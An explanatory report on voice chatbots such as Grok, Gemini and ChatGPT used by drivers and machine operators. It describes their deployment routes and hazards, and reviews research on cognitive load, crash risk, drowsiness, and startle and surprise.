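# General chatbots in cars and at the controls of machines: hazards, evidence and obligations

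## Where chatbots are used by drivers and machine operators

A general chatbot is a conversational system that runs on a large language model and can talk about any subject. Since 2025, carmakers, phone companies and the firms that train the models have been offering voice versions to drivers. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude can all now talk through a car's speakers.

Unlike most other chatbot users, a driver can injure somebody else with their next action. So can a pilot, or someone working an excavator beside a crew on foot. The term "person in control" covers anyone whose actions keep the vehicle or machine safe. A long-winded, rude or mistaken reply usually just wastes a little time or irritates a user at a desk, but it may lead a driver at motorway speed to injure someone.

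### How a voice chatbot works

When a driver speaks to a chatbot, microphones in the cabin pick up the voice and speech recognition software turns it into text. A language model, trained on an enormous quantity of writing to continue a text piece by piece, continues this text with a reply. Speech synthesis software then turns the reply into speech. Some newer models take in and produce sound directly, which shortens the pauses and allows for laughter, whispering and changes of tone.

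The model receives a system prompt before the driver's words. This is a set of standing instructions from the deployer, the company that puts the model into a car or an app. The deployer can use it to ask for short answers, rule out subjects, or set up a persona, which is a selectable personality or manner of speaking. The deployer may be a different company from the model developer, which trained the model. Tesla sells cars in which drivers can talk to Grok, but another company, xAI, built Grok and processes the conversations, according to Tesla's support page for owners, *Grok*. The processing happens outside the car, so Grok needs either Tesla's Premium Connectivity data plan or Wi-Fi.

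The steps described so far don't affect the vehicle. To let the model operate parts of the car, the deployer gives it a list of permitted actions, such as setting the cabin temperature or adding a stop to the route, and a format for requesting each one. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, ordinary software in the car carries it out. The list therefore determines what the chatbot can do to the car, and a software update can lengthen it overnight.

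Cars had voice control long before they had chatbots. Tesla's *Voice Commands*, a page of the owner's manual, gives examples including "Make it cooler", "Speed up the wipers" and "Open the glovebox". Tesla describes the system as one for natural requests, and the wording can vary, but each request either triggers one of a limited set of actions that engineers wrote beforehand or does nothing. An engineer could therefore, given enough time, test every action before the car went on sale. Some of the commands work only when the car is in Park, and Tesla gives its "Hey Tesla" voice assistant no access to safety and security features.

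Nobody can list all the replies a general chatbot might give. Carmakers promote this openness as an advantage, and it may be one for some tasks. With fixed voice commands, a driver who has forgotten the exact phrase for the defroster has to repeat the command or look for the button. Volvo Cars describes Gemini, Google's chatbot, as "moving beyond fixed voice commands" and as making interaction less distracting. But Google warns on its help page for drivers that Gemini makes mistakes, that drivers should not rely on it for safety-related matters while driving, and that its content filters may let through replies unsuitable for children in the car.

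### Chatbots built into the vehicle

A chatbot can reach the person in control by three routes. The carmaker can build it into the vehicle, a phone can project it onto the vehicle's screen and loudspeakers, or it can run on a phone with no link to the vehicle's systems. The route largely determines what information about the vehicle the model can receive and which companies can limit the chatbot.

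Tesla's built-in chatbot, Grok, shows how quickly a chatbot's powers can grow after the car has left the factory. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*, reported that all new Teslas had come with Grok since 12 July 2025 and that it could not work the windows or the air conditioning. According to the release notes, Grok "does not issue commands to your car" (quoted in Carroll, *Tesla Picked a Weird Time to Add Grok to Its Vehicles*).

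Grok next gained navigation, in the holiday update of late 2025 according to the enthusiast site TeslaMagz. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes from 15 February, lists adding and editing destinations as a beta feature. Tesla launched Grok in Britain and the rest of Europe that February. The modes there included Therapist, Storyteller and Conspiracy as well as a plain Assistant, according to The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe*. A spring update added the wake word "Hey Grok". The summer update gave Grok control of phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update*.

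In September the new Model Y owner's manual listed sending and receiving texts by voice through Grok as a future function. 凤凰网's *车主手册披露：特斯拉Grok将支持语音收发短信功能* (2026), which reported on the manual, also says Elon Musk has confirmed that a future version will let Grok operate Full Self-Driving, the Tesla system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Later that month Tesla began connecting Grok to outside services. Subscribers to the SuperGrok Heavy plan can order coffee, manage a calendar or prepare work documents by voice from the driver's seat, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026).

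Tesla's earlier voice commands could already place a call, set the temperature and open the glovebox. Now one system does these things and also talks about any subject, in a persona the driver chooses, so a driver can use the same assistant to warm the seat and to argue about politics.

Google is bringing Gemini to many makes of car through Android Automotive, its software for cars. T3's *Millions of Android Automotive cars are finally getting Gemini* explains that this software runs in the vehicle itself, not on a phone, and is in more than 50 models. Carmakers sell it as "Google built-in". In *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, Agnihotri (2026) announced on 30 April that Gemini would begin replacing the older Google Assistant in these cars, first in US English. If a driver says it is foggy and freezing, Gemini can turn up the heat and switch on the defroster. It can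 also use the manufacturer's manual for that model to answer questions, and hold open-ended conversations through Gemini Live, a beta feature.

GM (2026) says about 4 million vehicles in the United States, from model year 2022 onward, are eligible for the update. Volvo is offering it for cars as old as 2020, also starting in the United States. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models with Google built-in*, Polestar began its American rollout on 30 April. Electrek reports that in China, assistants using language models are now standard even in cheaper cars.

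GM also recommends Gemini to landscapers, service technicians and long-haul operators who manage several stops, tight schedules and heavy equipment. It suggests asking Gemini for the cheapest fuel on the route or for parking that fits a trailer. For these drivers, the chatbot is part of the job, and their employers have an interest in how they use it.

### Chatbots projected from a phone

Android Auto and Apple's CarPlay run apps on a phone and use the car's display, microphones and loudspeakers. Gemini began arriving on Android Auto on 20 November 2025, in 45 languages. *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) puts the number of cars that support Android Auto at over 250 million. That figure is an upper limit on Gemini's reach, because only people who have already switched to Gemini on their phones get it in the car. GM's figure of 4 million also counts eligible vehicles. Neither figure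 measures how many drivers talk to Gemini, or for how long.

Apple opened CarPlay to chatbots later and more narrowly. AppleInsider reported that the iOS 26.4 update of 24 March 2026 added a category for voice-driven conversational apps, which developers need Apple's approval to use. ChatGPT was among the first to appear, it reported. Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service, had joined by May (MacRumors, *Google Maps for CarPlay Getting Gemini AI*, 2026). Hall (2026), in *CarPlay now works with five major chatbot apps*, counted Anthropic's Claude as the fifth in early September. Gemini's own app followed in November and can catch drivers up on unread email (AppleInsider, *Google brings the Gemini app to Apple CarPlay*, 2026).

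These apps have less access to the car than a built-in assistant. ChatGPT in CarPlay has no access to maps, vehicle information or live location, and it cannot control the car or other apps, according to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*. A driver who asks about a warning light will get an answer about cars in general unless they name the model. Claude cannot control the vehicle either. Notebookcheck's *Claude on CarPlay* reports that only Siri, Apple's own assistant, responds to a wake word.

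Because of that last limit, beginning a new conversation takes several steps. OpenAI's instructions are to select ChatGPT on the screen, select a new voice chat, and wait for the text to change from "Connecting" to "Listening". A phone setting skips some of these steps by opening the app directly in voice mode. OpenAI advises people to set up the app before driving and to avoid interacting with the device while the vehicle is moving, but the same page introduces the product as a way to start a voice conversation while you drive, which seems hard to do without interacting with the device.

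### Chatbots on a phone with no link to the vehicle

The remaining route needs no cooperation from the vehicle's manufacturer. Anyone can open a chatbot's voice mode on a phone in a dashboard mount, or talk to it through earbuds. This works in a twenty-year-old car and, wherever there is a signal, in the cab of a tractor or an excavator. At most, the vehicle is a Bluetooth loudspeaker. The carmaker does not choose the chatbot's persona, and Apple's and Google's screen rules for CarPlay and Android Auto apps do not apply.

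The deployer of a chatbot phone app has little information for distinguishing drivers from people on a sofa. A phone can estimate its own speed, but a train passenger also moves fast, and an excavator that is barely moving along the ground can still injure someone with the swing of its arm. A model's deployment context is the set of facts about where and for whom it is running. In a phone app, the model may have none of these facts except what the user happens to mention.

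Gemini is available in all three ways, so a driver who changes cars may hear the same familiar voice and not notice that the chatbot can no longer access the owner's manual.

### Four hazards

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres while its driver listens to a ten-second chatbot reply. Such a reply can do harm in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

Talking with a chatbot can take a driver's attention. Suppose a driver has asked for help choosing a mortgage and hears, "The first offer is cheaper until year five, so with the fees added, which would you rather be paying in year eight?" To answer, the driver has to hold figures in mind and compare them. This uses part of a limited mental capacity, which psychologists call cognitive load, even if both eyes stay on the road. Making the model more truthful or polite does not reduce this load, and making the model more interesting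 may well increase it.

Companies encourage this kind of talk. Kim suggests that drivers rehearse a wedding speech with Gemini and promises to turn "drive time" into "done time"; GM suggests practising a conversation with the boss about a promotion. Digital Today, summarising a CNBC report from April 2026, describes a Tesla owner, Mike Nelson, who now asks Grok questions on journeys where he used to play music or podcasts. Nelson said that Grok had truly changed his driving, but also that it was still very dangerous. Drivers have always talked to passengers, so studies need to compare talking to a chatbot with talking to a passenger, making a phone call or listening to the radio.

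A reply can also startle or surprise the driver. For example, a chatbot telling a sea story might suddenly shout, "Look out! Rocks dead ahead!" The sudden loudness can startle the driver, causing an involuntary jolt before any thought. The words surprise the driver because they do not fit what the driver was expecting, and the driver has to make sense of them, perhaps by searching the road for an obstacle or by braking. A quiet voice that speaks when nobody has just addressed it may surprise without startling. A mild example is the Grok reminders that Tesla drivers can set to play when the car turns into their own driveway.

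A chatbot can also upset a driver with what it says, even if it speaks at an even volume and repeats a message word for word. Gemini offers summaries of unread mail on Android Auto, and a driver who asks for such a summary could hear, "Your doctor's office has emailed to say that the biopsy found cancer, and they would like you to call today." Offensive speech has had more publicity. Carroll observed that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" within the two weeks before Tesla announced it for cars. But even a filter that caught every insult would not block news like the biopsy result.

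A chatbot can also give a wrong answer that the driver acts on. It might say, for example, that the red oil-can light is only a service reminder and that the driver can carry on to the next town. In most cars that light means the engine has lost oil pressure, and if the driver carries on, the engine may fail in fast traffic. This can happen to a calm and attentive driver, because the harm comes from trusting the answer. Tesla encourages that trust when it presents Grok as able to interpret dashboard alerts, and so does Google when it advertises answers from the owner's manual, despite what its help page advises about safety-related matters.

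When a chatbot controls vehicle functions, its mistakes can take effect before the driver has a chance to judge them. According to Digital Today's summary, Grok gave different answers to the same question during the CNBC ride, and some navigation commands did not produce the intended route. A wrong destination is usually only a nuisance, although it can prompt a late lane change. If Tesla lets Grok operate Full Self-Driving, a misheard request could affect how the car moves.

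## How much attention a conversation with a chatbot takes

Driver distraction is the diversion of attention from activities critical for safe driving to a competing activity. Reading a text message takes a driver's eyes off the road, and typing one also takes a hand off the wheel. Talking to a chatbot may do neither, but it still adds cognitive load. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) summarises the international standard on the subject, which describes load as demand for operations such as planning, making decisions, detecting errors, holding information in short-term memory and overcoming habits. A driver comparing two mortgages with Gemini is doing at least two of these things, and would also be doing them if comparing the mortgages silently.

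Drivers usually look away from the road less with voice controls than with a touchscreen, but voice controls don't always reduce mental load. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* describes tests of a Chevrolet and a Volvo from 2013. Drivers looked away less often and for shorter periods with the voice systems than with the manual ones, but rated the voice systems as more work. Mental load also affects what drivers notice while looking at the road. In *Distracted driving*, a research summary for the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Reagan reports that drivers on the phone tend to fix their gaze on the centre of the road and may fail to register an object they are looking straight at.

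### How researchers measure load and glances

Cognitive load has no unit, so researchers infer it from how much worse people get at another task. In the detection response task, or DRT, the driver wears a button on one finger and either a small vibrator on the collarbone or a small red light near one eye. Every three to five seconds the device buzzes or lights up, and the driver presses the button as soon as they notice. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal begins counts as a hit, and a later press or no press counts as a miss. The driver does this while only driving and again while also talking. Researchers attribute any extra misses or slower responses during the conversation to cognitive load.

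People respond faster to a stronger buzz in the DRT, so miss rates from two laboratories with different equipment are hard to compare. The DRT is also an extra task for the driver. When Stojmenova and Sodnik added it to a simulated motorway drive, people held their speed less steadily and took longer over their other task. Missing a buzz also doesn't necessarily mean a driver would miss a pedestrian, since a driver might sensibly ignore the buzzer for a moment to watch a cyclist.

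To measure how long drivers look away from the road, researchers use glasses that film the scene ahead and track where the eyes point. They mark each glance at the screen, then calculate the average length of a glance and the total eyes-off-road time, which is the sum of all glances away during one task. American guidelines for screens limit a glance to two seconds. The government's guidelines limit the total to 12 seconds, and the industry's limit it to 20. A long conversation can exceed the limit on the total even if every glance is short. A driver who glances at the screen for half a second in every ten seconds will reach 12 seconds after four minutes.

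### Gemini Live on public roads

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to study drivers talking to Gemini Live in ordinary traffic. The researchers recruited 32 people around Bowie, Maryland, to reach a target of 24, and excluded six for reasons that included driving ability, leaving early and equipment failure. The target group had equal numbers of men and women in four age bands from 18 to 60, and all of them used a voice assistant at least three times a week. Participants drove a 2025 Chevrolet with a pre-release version of Gemini Live running through Android Auto. The route avoided highways and heavy traffic and had a top speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

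Throughout the drive, people followed directions on the car's screen with the spoken directions turned off. In the low-load condition, they only drove and followed the directions. In another condition, they also made a hands-free call to an experimenter. Drivers had two kinds of conversation with Gemini, "single-turn", in which they asked something and got one reply, and "multi-turn", in which they and Gemini went back and forth at least twice. They tapped the screen twice to start Gemini Live, and tapped again or said "stop" to end it.

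The high-load condition was a memory task called operation span. The driver hears an equation such as "6/3 + 1 = 3", says whether it is true, and then hears a short word to remember. After two to five rounds, the driver has to recall all the words in order, which is hard even for someone who isn't driving.

| Task, in addition to following directions | DRT signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total glance time per task | Length of task |
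|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 5 min |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | about 1.5 min planned |
| Gemini Live, single-turn | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 35 s |
| Gemini Live, multi-turn | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | just over 2 min |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 6 min |

Compared with directions only, talking to Gemini raised the miss rate by 14 to 16 percentage points, and talking to a person on the phone raised it by 14. These increases were about three-fifths to two-thirds as large as the increase from the memory task. Response times followed the same pattern, averaging 0.89 seconds with directions only, 0.99 during multi-turn conversations and 1.03 during the memory task. Monk and colleagues give these times less weight because drivers missed more than a fifth of the signals in every condition, and the averages exclude missed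 signals.

Load did not build up as conversations went on. Neither misses nor response times rose with the number of turns or the minutes elapsed. However, the researchers had too few long conversations to look beyond 14 turns or six minutes, and many commutes last longer than that.

The average glance was far below two seconds in every condition. Total glance time is harder to interpret because the tasks differed so much in length. Only single questions met the government's criterion, which requires at least 85% of drivers to keep their total below 12 seconds. Multi-turn conversations and phone calls met only the industry's looser limit. But drivers spent the largest share of their time looking at the screen when asking a single question, about a sixth of the task, compared with about a twelfth of a multi-turn conversation. This is probably because the taps needed to start and stop Gemini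 take up more of a short task. Single questions also had an average gap between glances of only 3.9 seconds. In all the other conditions the average gap was over six seconds, which Monk and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider long enough for a driver to rebuild a picture of the road.

The typical driver strongly disagreed that talking to Gemini had required a lot of mental effort, even though drivers missed about 50% more signals while talking to it than with directions only. This matters because drivers who feel no strain have little reason to stop talking.

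Monk and colleagues conclude that voice chatbots are about as demanding as hands-free calls, "supporting their safe deployment in the driving environment". This argument requires both that talking to Gemini is about as demanding as a phone call and that phone calls are safe enough.

The evidence for the first step is decent but not as strong as the conclusion suggests. The researchers found no significant difference between Gemini and a phone call, which could mean that the two are equally demanding or that 24 drivers were too few to tell them apart. For single questions, a rough 95% interval calculated from the paper's means and test statistic puts the true miss rate between about 4 points lower and 7 points higher than on a phone call. Monk and colleagues say that the DRT is good at separating very easy tasks from very hard ones but much less good at separating tasks in the middle. To show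 that Gemini and a phone call are equally demanding, they would have had to decide beforehand how big a difference matters and then show that the real one is smaller.

The lack of a significant difference between two tasks does not show that they are equally demanding. In the same table, the miss rates for single questions to Gemini (44.5%) and for the memory task (52.3%) also did not differ significantly, but it is implausible that asking one question is as demanding as doing sums while memorising a list of words. The typical driver in the study would happily use Gemini at the wheel but was much less willing to do the memory task there.

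Google, which had a stake in the result, hired the consulting firm Exponent to run the test, according to Exponent's website. Three of the five authors work for Exponent and the other two, Gregory Fitch and Dara Gruber, work for Google, which also helped conceive the study and decide to submit it for publication. Google's involvement is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the test, particularly since so much depends on the choice of route, participants and what to compare Gemini with. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper reports some figures unfavorable to Gemini, such as the multi-turn conversations' failure to meet the government's criterion.

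Some of these choices probably made Gemini look easier to use than it would be for the public. The drivers regularly used voice assistants, had practised each task on the road, and drove in light traffic. The researchers could also replace a trial with a practice trial if the driver made a mistake, such as missing a turn, or if traffic was unusually difficult. There are sound reasons for this, but missing a turn is a mistake one would expect from a driver absorbed in conversation. Other features worked against Gemini. The connection dropped in places, and the experimenter told drivers when to talk, whereas on their own they could wait for a quiet stretch of road.

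The conversations were also ordinary, on subjects that the drivers chose or the experimenter suggested, and no reply was designed to shock or upset anyone. When a student driver ahead braked suddenly, the experimenter paused the conversation until the participant felt ready to go on. The miss rates therefore reflect pleasant conversations that someone in the car could pause.

### ChatGPT in a driving simulator

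More surprisingly, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT on the Road* that people drove more steadily when they could talk to a chatbot. Forty drivers, with an average age of 24, each completed three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulator with a moving seat. They drove once with no assistant, once with a scripted one and once with CARA, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in an order that varied from person to person. The road had no turnings, and each drive included four unpleasant events, such as a dog running out, a car cutting in or somebody honking from behind.

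After each event, both assistants offered some sympathy in the same words and voice, played by a hidden operator. Drivers could have a conversation only with CARA, either by answering it or by saying "Hey, CARA" at any time. Talking to it was optional, and a few drivers never did.

Bond and colleagues measured how much acceleration and lane position varied during each drive. Lower numbers mean smoother driving.

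| Variation in | No assistant | Scripted assistant | ChatGPT-based assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Lane position | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Variation was 15% to 22% lower with CARA than with no assistant, and all three measures were also significantly lower than with the scripted assistant. Steering effort did not differ significantly between any two conditions. Of the 39 people whose first choice was recorded, 25 preferred CARA, even though it did not adequately handle about 35% of requests because of speech recognition errors, a poor connection and a lack of access to navigation or music.

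Bond and colleagues had expected conversation to distract drivers. They attribute their unexpected result to drivers choosing when to talk, which let them save it for the easy parts of the drive. The amount of talk fits this explanation. Drivers said 251 things to CARA, or about six per drive, not counting replies to its sympathetic remarks and the exchanges that followed them. These ranged from asking about the speed limit to requesting an explanation of a linear programming method. In Monk and colleagues' study, by contrast, the experimenter told drivers when to talk, and their multi-turn conversations lasted just over two minutes on average.

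Bond and colleagues did not measure load, so these results don't show that chatbots reduce it. They also didn't measure how quickly people reacted to the dog or the car cutting in, and smooth driving is a poor substitute for either measurement. Reagan notes that when researchers pool experiments on phone calls, they find slower reactions but little or no effect on lane keeping. A driver deep in conversation can hold a lane well and still brake late, and a driver who failed to notice a hazard might pass it smoothly.

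Another possibility is that the straight simulated road was boring and an occasional chat kept people alert. Novelty may also have helped, since no participant reported having used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving before. The benefit might therefore disappear on a busy road or after a month of use.

### Whether load alone causes crashes

Researchers have long disagreed about the second step in Monk and colleagues' argument, that hands-free calls are low-risk. In experiments, people who talk while driving react more slowly, but several research teams have found in recordings of everyday driving that drivers who talk crash no more often than those who don't.

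*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the larger experiments, which tested 257 people aged 21 to 70 in ten models of car on a residential loop in Salt Lake City with a 25 mph limit. The drivers used the car's voice commands to call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio, then took the car home for five days to practise before a second test. After practising, they still responded to DRT signals 41.8% more slowly when using the voice commands than when just driving, and their hit rate was 8.5% lower. Older drivers responded more slowly than younger ones even when just driving, and using the voice system widened the gap from 18% to 30%.

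These were old-fashioned command systems, so the figures don't carry over directly to chatbots, but some of the reasons behind them do. Strayer and colleagues rate tasks from 1 (just driving) to 5 (the operation span task). They found that listening to the radio or an audiobook was not very distracting, and that talking to a passenger or on the phone rated about 2. The voice commands in the ten cars averaged 3.34, and an early version of Siri rated above 4, although drivers neither touched the phone nor looked at it. The researchers blamed Siri's errors. It responded differently to what seemed to be the same command, and people who made a mistake in a message had to start again. A chatbot that understands ordinary speech should avoid much of this, which may be why Gemini's results were close to those for a phone call. CARA's many failures suggest that some systems still have the problem.

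Strayer and colleagues also found no systematic difference between human and synthetic voices reading out messages, but having to reply raised the rating from 2 to 3. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* describes a similar result from a laboratory experiment, in which talking delayed people's eye movements towards a target but listening did not. So a chatbot that ends every answer with a question probably takes more attention than one that only answers, however natural its voice.

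Researchers have studied phone calls far more than chatbots. *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird, Simmons and colleagues, 2018) combined 93 studies containing 106 experiments. Hand-held calls, hands-free calls and conversations with passengers all made driving worse, according to a release on Newswise. Monk and colleagues describe the combined effect as a moderate increase in reaction time to hazards, along with slower and less reliable detection of things at the edge of view. They accept these findings but base their case for safety on the other kind of evidence.

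That evidence comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers install cameras and sensors in people's cars and record them driving as usual for months or years. The researchers then compare what drivers were doing in the seconds before crashes and near-crashes with what they were doing during ordinary stretches of driving. If drivers were on the phone just before 6% of crashes and during 6% of ordinary driving, calls would not seem to raise the risk. If the first figure were 12%, the risk would be about double.

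Monk and colleagues cite analyses led by Fitch (2013), Victor (2015) and Dingus (2019), among others, as showing no added risk of a crash or near-crash from phone conversations, including hands-free ones. They conclude from this literature that only tasks involving the eyes and hands raise crash risk. Gregory Fitch, who led the 2013 analysis and contributed to the 2019 one, now works at Google and co-wrote the Gemini study.

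Reagan reports more mixed results from a project that recorded more than 3,000 American drivers for up to three years between 2010 and 2013. Three analyses of the data found that talking on a phone significantly increased crash risk compared with driving with no visible distraction, although in one of these the increase was limited to drivers aged 16 to 29. Two others found no significant increase for hand-held calls. Dingus led one analysis in each group. Published estimates for typing and otherwise handling a phone are much more consistent, putting the risk at two to six times that of undistracted driving.

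The usual explanation for why the experiments and the recordings differ is that drivers compensate. They may slow down, leave more room, or stop talking when the road gets difficult. In an experiment, somebody tells them when to talk, so they can't choose to stop. On this view, talking slows a driver's reactions, as the experiments show, but drivers mostly talk when slow reactions matter less.

This explanation is plausible and fits Bond and colleagues' results, but there are several problems with relying on it. The pooled experiments that Reagan cites found little or no effect of phone calls on speed or following distance, which suggests that drivers don't leave themselves much extra room while they talk. They would then have to compensate mainly by choosing the right moment to talk. But Strayer and colleagues found that responses were still slower than normal up to 27 seconds after a driver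 had finished with the voice system, and a car at 25 mph travels about 300 metres in that time. Somebody who waits for a red light to ask a question may still be recovering when the light turns green. Scientific American's *Distracted Driving Is More Dangerous Than People Realize, New Research Shows* describes later experiments led by Strayer that also found effects lasting longer than people expect. Drivers also can only compensate for load that they notice, and most of the people talking to Gemini didn't notice it.

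Because crashes are rare, even a large recording project may miss a modest increase in risk. Hands-free calls are also harder to identify on camera than handheld ones, since a driver on a hands-free call may look like someone singing along to the radio. Drivers also choose when to make calls. If they call mainly on empty roads, calls will look safer than they would be in heavy traffic, and a product that encourages people to talk for the whole drive could lead them to talk in heavy traffic too.

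It is also unclear whether people would compensate in the same way with a chatbot. The University of Illinois' *Talking while driving safest with someone who can see what you see* describes a simulator experiment in which the safest partner to talk to was a remote one who shared the driver's view by videophone. Bond and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which passengers paused or changed the subject when driving got harder, and drivers made fewer errors than when talking on a hands-free phone. Caird and colleagues' pooled results show no such advantage for passengers on average, so the benefit may depend on how attentive the passenger is. A chatbot that can't see the road is at best like a phone caller, though a driver can ignore it mid-sentence without being rude.

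The evidence as a whole makes it likely that an ordinary hands-free conversation is much less dangerous than typing on a phone, but it doesn't show that the added risk is zero, even for phone calls. There is almost no crash evidence for chatbots. The recordings that Reagan describes ended about a decade before anyone could talk to Gemini in a car, and Reagan lists the effect of voice recognition technology on crash risk as unknown.

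### Talking to stay awake

Some extra mental load may help a drowsy driver. People on long, monotonous drives tend to lose alertness because they have too little to do, and a conversation gives them something to do. Bond and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Atchley and others in which people drove for 80 to 90 minutes. Those who did a verbal task during the last part of the drive stayed in their lane better, even though they were tired.

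*Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a chatbot in a real car. The car drove itself at up to 50 km/h on a closed track in Australia, and the 40 participants only had to be ready to take over when prompted. After half an hour with videos and some practice takeovers, they sat through seven identical three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with Zoe, an assistant running on GPT-4, which asked what they could see around them and whether they had spotted any wildlife, while the other 15 sat in silence.

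Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 at the start of the drive, before the fifth lap and before the seventh. The two groups' first two ratings did not differ significantly. On the last one, the people who had talked to Zoe were significantly less sleepy than the others, and less sleepy than they had been two laps earlier. One participant called the conversation boring but alerting.

People gave that final rating about a minute after Zoe had stopped talking, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The ratings were self-reported, and since the comparison group had silence, a song on the radio might have worked as well. Cockram and colleagues also summarise an earlier simulator study of self-driving, in which people with a human-operated voice assistant were 39% more likely to take over the car successfully. Successful takeover is a more useful measure than sleepiness,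 but these people were not steering at the time. For people who are steering, the best case for a chatbot is a drowsy hour on an empty motorway, and even there the conversation competes with driving for the attention they have left.

Some participants said that talking with Zoe made it harder to focus on the road, and they tended to be the ones who had not been getting sleepy.

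## What a sudden or unexpected output does to the person in control

A chatbot can disrupt driving with a single sound or sentence, even if the driver wasn't talking to it. Startle and surprise have different causes and call for different precautions, though people often use the words interchangeably and one event can produce both. For example, capping the volume makes a startle less likely but doesn't make a strange remark less surprising.

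### Startle

Startle is an involuntary bodily and emotional response to an abrupt, intense stimulus that may be a threat. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reflex that begins it. Typically within 100 milliseconds of a loud bang, a person blinks and grimaces, their shoulders rise, their elbows bend and their fingers curl. The reflex briefly interrupts whatever they were doing, and in a driver it affects the arms and fingers needed to hold the wheel.

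The startle reflex lasts about 0.3 seconds if it is mild and up to 1.5 seconds if it is intense, according to *Performance Recovery Following Startle* (Thackray, 1988), a review of the laboratory evidence written for the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

If the threat seems real, a stress response follows. The heart beats faster, blood pressure rises, breathing quickens and the body releases the hormone cortisol. Attention shifts from other tasks to the threat. If the driver sees straight away that the bang was only a trailer hitting a pothole, the response can die down quickly.

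### Surprise

Surprise is a person's response to an event that doesn't match what they expected and that they have to make sense of. It can happen without any noise.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model of how pilots respond to unexpected events. In their model, people understand a situation through a "frame", a mental structure built from experience that connects what they perceive and suggests what to do about it. Gardini, Chiavelli and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Models of Startle, Surprise and Automation Bias*, explain the model's steps. A person perceives something, appraises it, acts, and perceives the result. This loop takes little effort while events fit the frame. When something doesn't fit, the person is surprised and has to find or build a frame that does, which Landman and colleagues call reframing.

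A driver listening to spoken directions might hear, "At the next roundabout, tell Anna I'm sorry about the sofa." The driver's frame is that the voice is giving directions, and the second half of the sentence doesn't fit. A driver who knows that the phone sometimes reads out text messages can reframe almost at once, but one who has never heard it do this may wonder whether they misheard or missed the turn. People also tend to keep their first frame and explain away whatever contradicts it.

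Landman and colleagues' model links surprise to startle through stress. They argue that startle and acute stress make reframing harder, because it takes deliberate thought. An event that both startles and surprises a driver may therefore be worse than one that does only one of these, because the driver has to work out what happened while stress makes it harder to think.

### How each can occur without the other

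In *Rate of Initial Recovery and Subsequent Radar Monitoring Performance*, Thackray and Touchstone (1983) compared the two responses directly. Thirty students each watched a simulated air traffic radar screen for an hour, until the radar failed and a one-second burst of noise came from a loudspeaker behind them. Half heard it at 67 decibels, slightly louder than ordinary conversation, and half at 104 decibels. When they heard it, they had to turn to another panel and start pressing keys to match numbers on a display.

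The quieter noise surprised the students who heard it but did not startle them. On video, they showed no sign of the startle reflex, and their hearts briefly slowed, as hearts tend to when people turn their attention to something new. Everyone who heard the louder noise jerked visibly, and their hearts sped up, even though the researchers had warned all the students that the noise might be startlingly loud.

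Startle with no surprise at all is harder to produce, because people who know a bang is coming seldom know exactly when. Chen and colleagues tried to produce it by warning pilots of thunderstorms and then simulating a lightning strike. On scales from 1 to 5, the pilots rated the strike 3.28 for startle, the highest of any event in the experiment, but also 3.44 for surprise. A display that suddenly went blank scored 3.94 for surprise and only 2.07 for startle. An everyday example of startle alone is flinching when a friend pops a balloon, after you have watched the pin go in.

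### Pilots who had to fly and answer at the same time

The lightning and the blank display occurred in two of the eight short flights that Chen and colleagues gave to each of 26 professional pilots. The pilots flew alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine plane. Two of the flights were uneventful. In the other six, something went wrong, such as an engine failing or heavy cargo sliding towards the tail.

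During each flight, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and pressed a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers measured how much more slowly the pilots responded to the ten numbers after the event than they had while sitting on the runway. After each flight, the pilots rated their agreement with statements about startle, such as "It made me physically flinch", and about surprise, such as "I did not see it coming".

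Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a response 49 milliseconds slower, after the researchers allowed for differences between pilots and between flights. For surprise, the estimate was 2 milliseconds per point, which was not statistically significant. Neither rating was significantly related to how many numbers the pilots got right.

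Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add only about 0.2 seconds to a response. Having to deal with a problem mattered more, since an engine failure slowed responses by about 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after allowing for startle and surprise. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but pilots responded about as quickly after it as during a normal take-off, probably because it required no action. The researchers had also told pilots to put flying first, so some slow answers may have reflected good judgement. Pilots rated their startle after each flight, so those who remembered fumbling the numbers may have assumed they had been startled.

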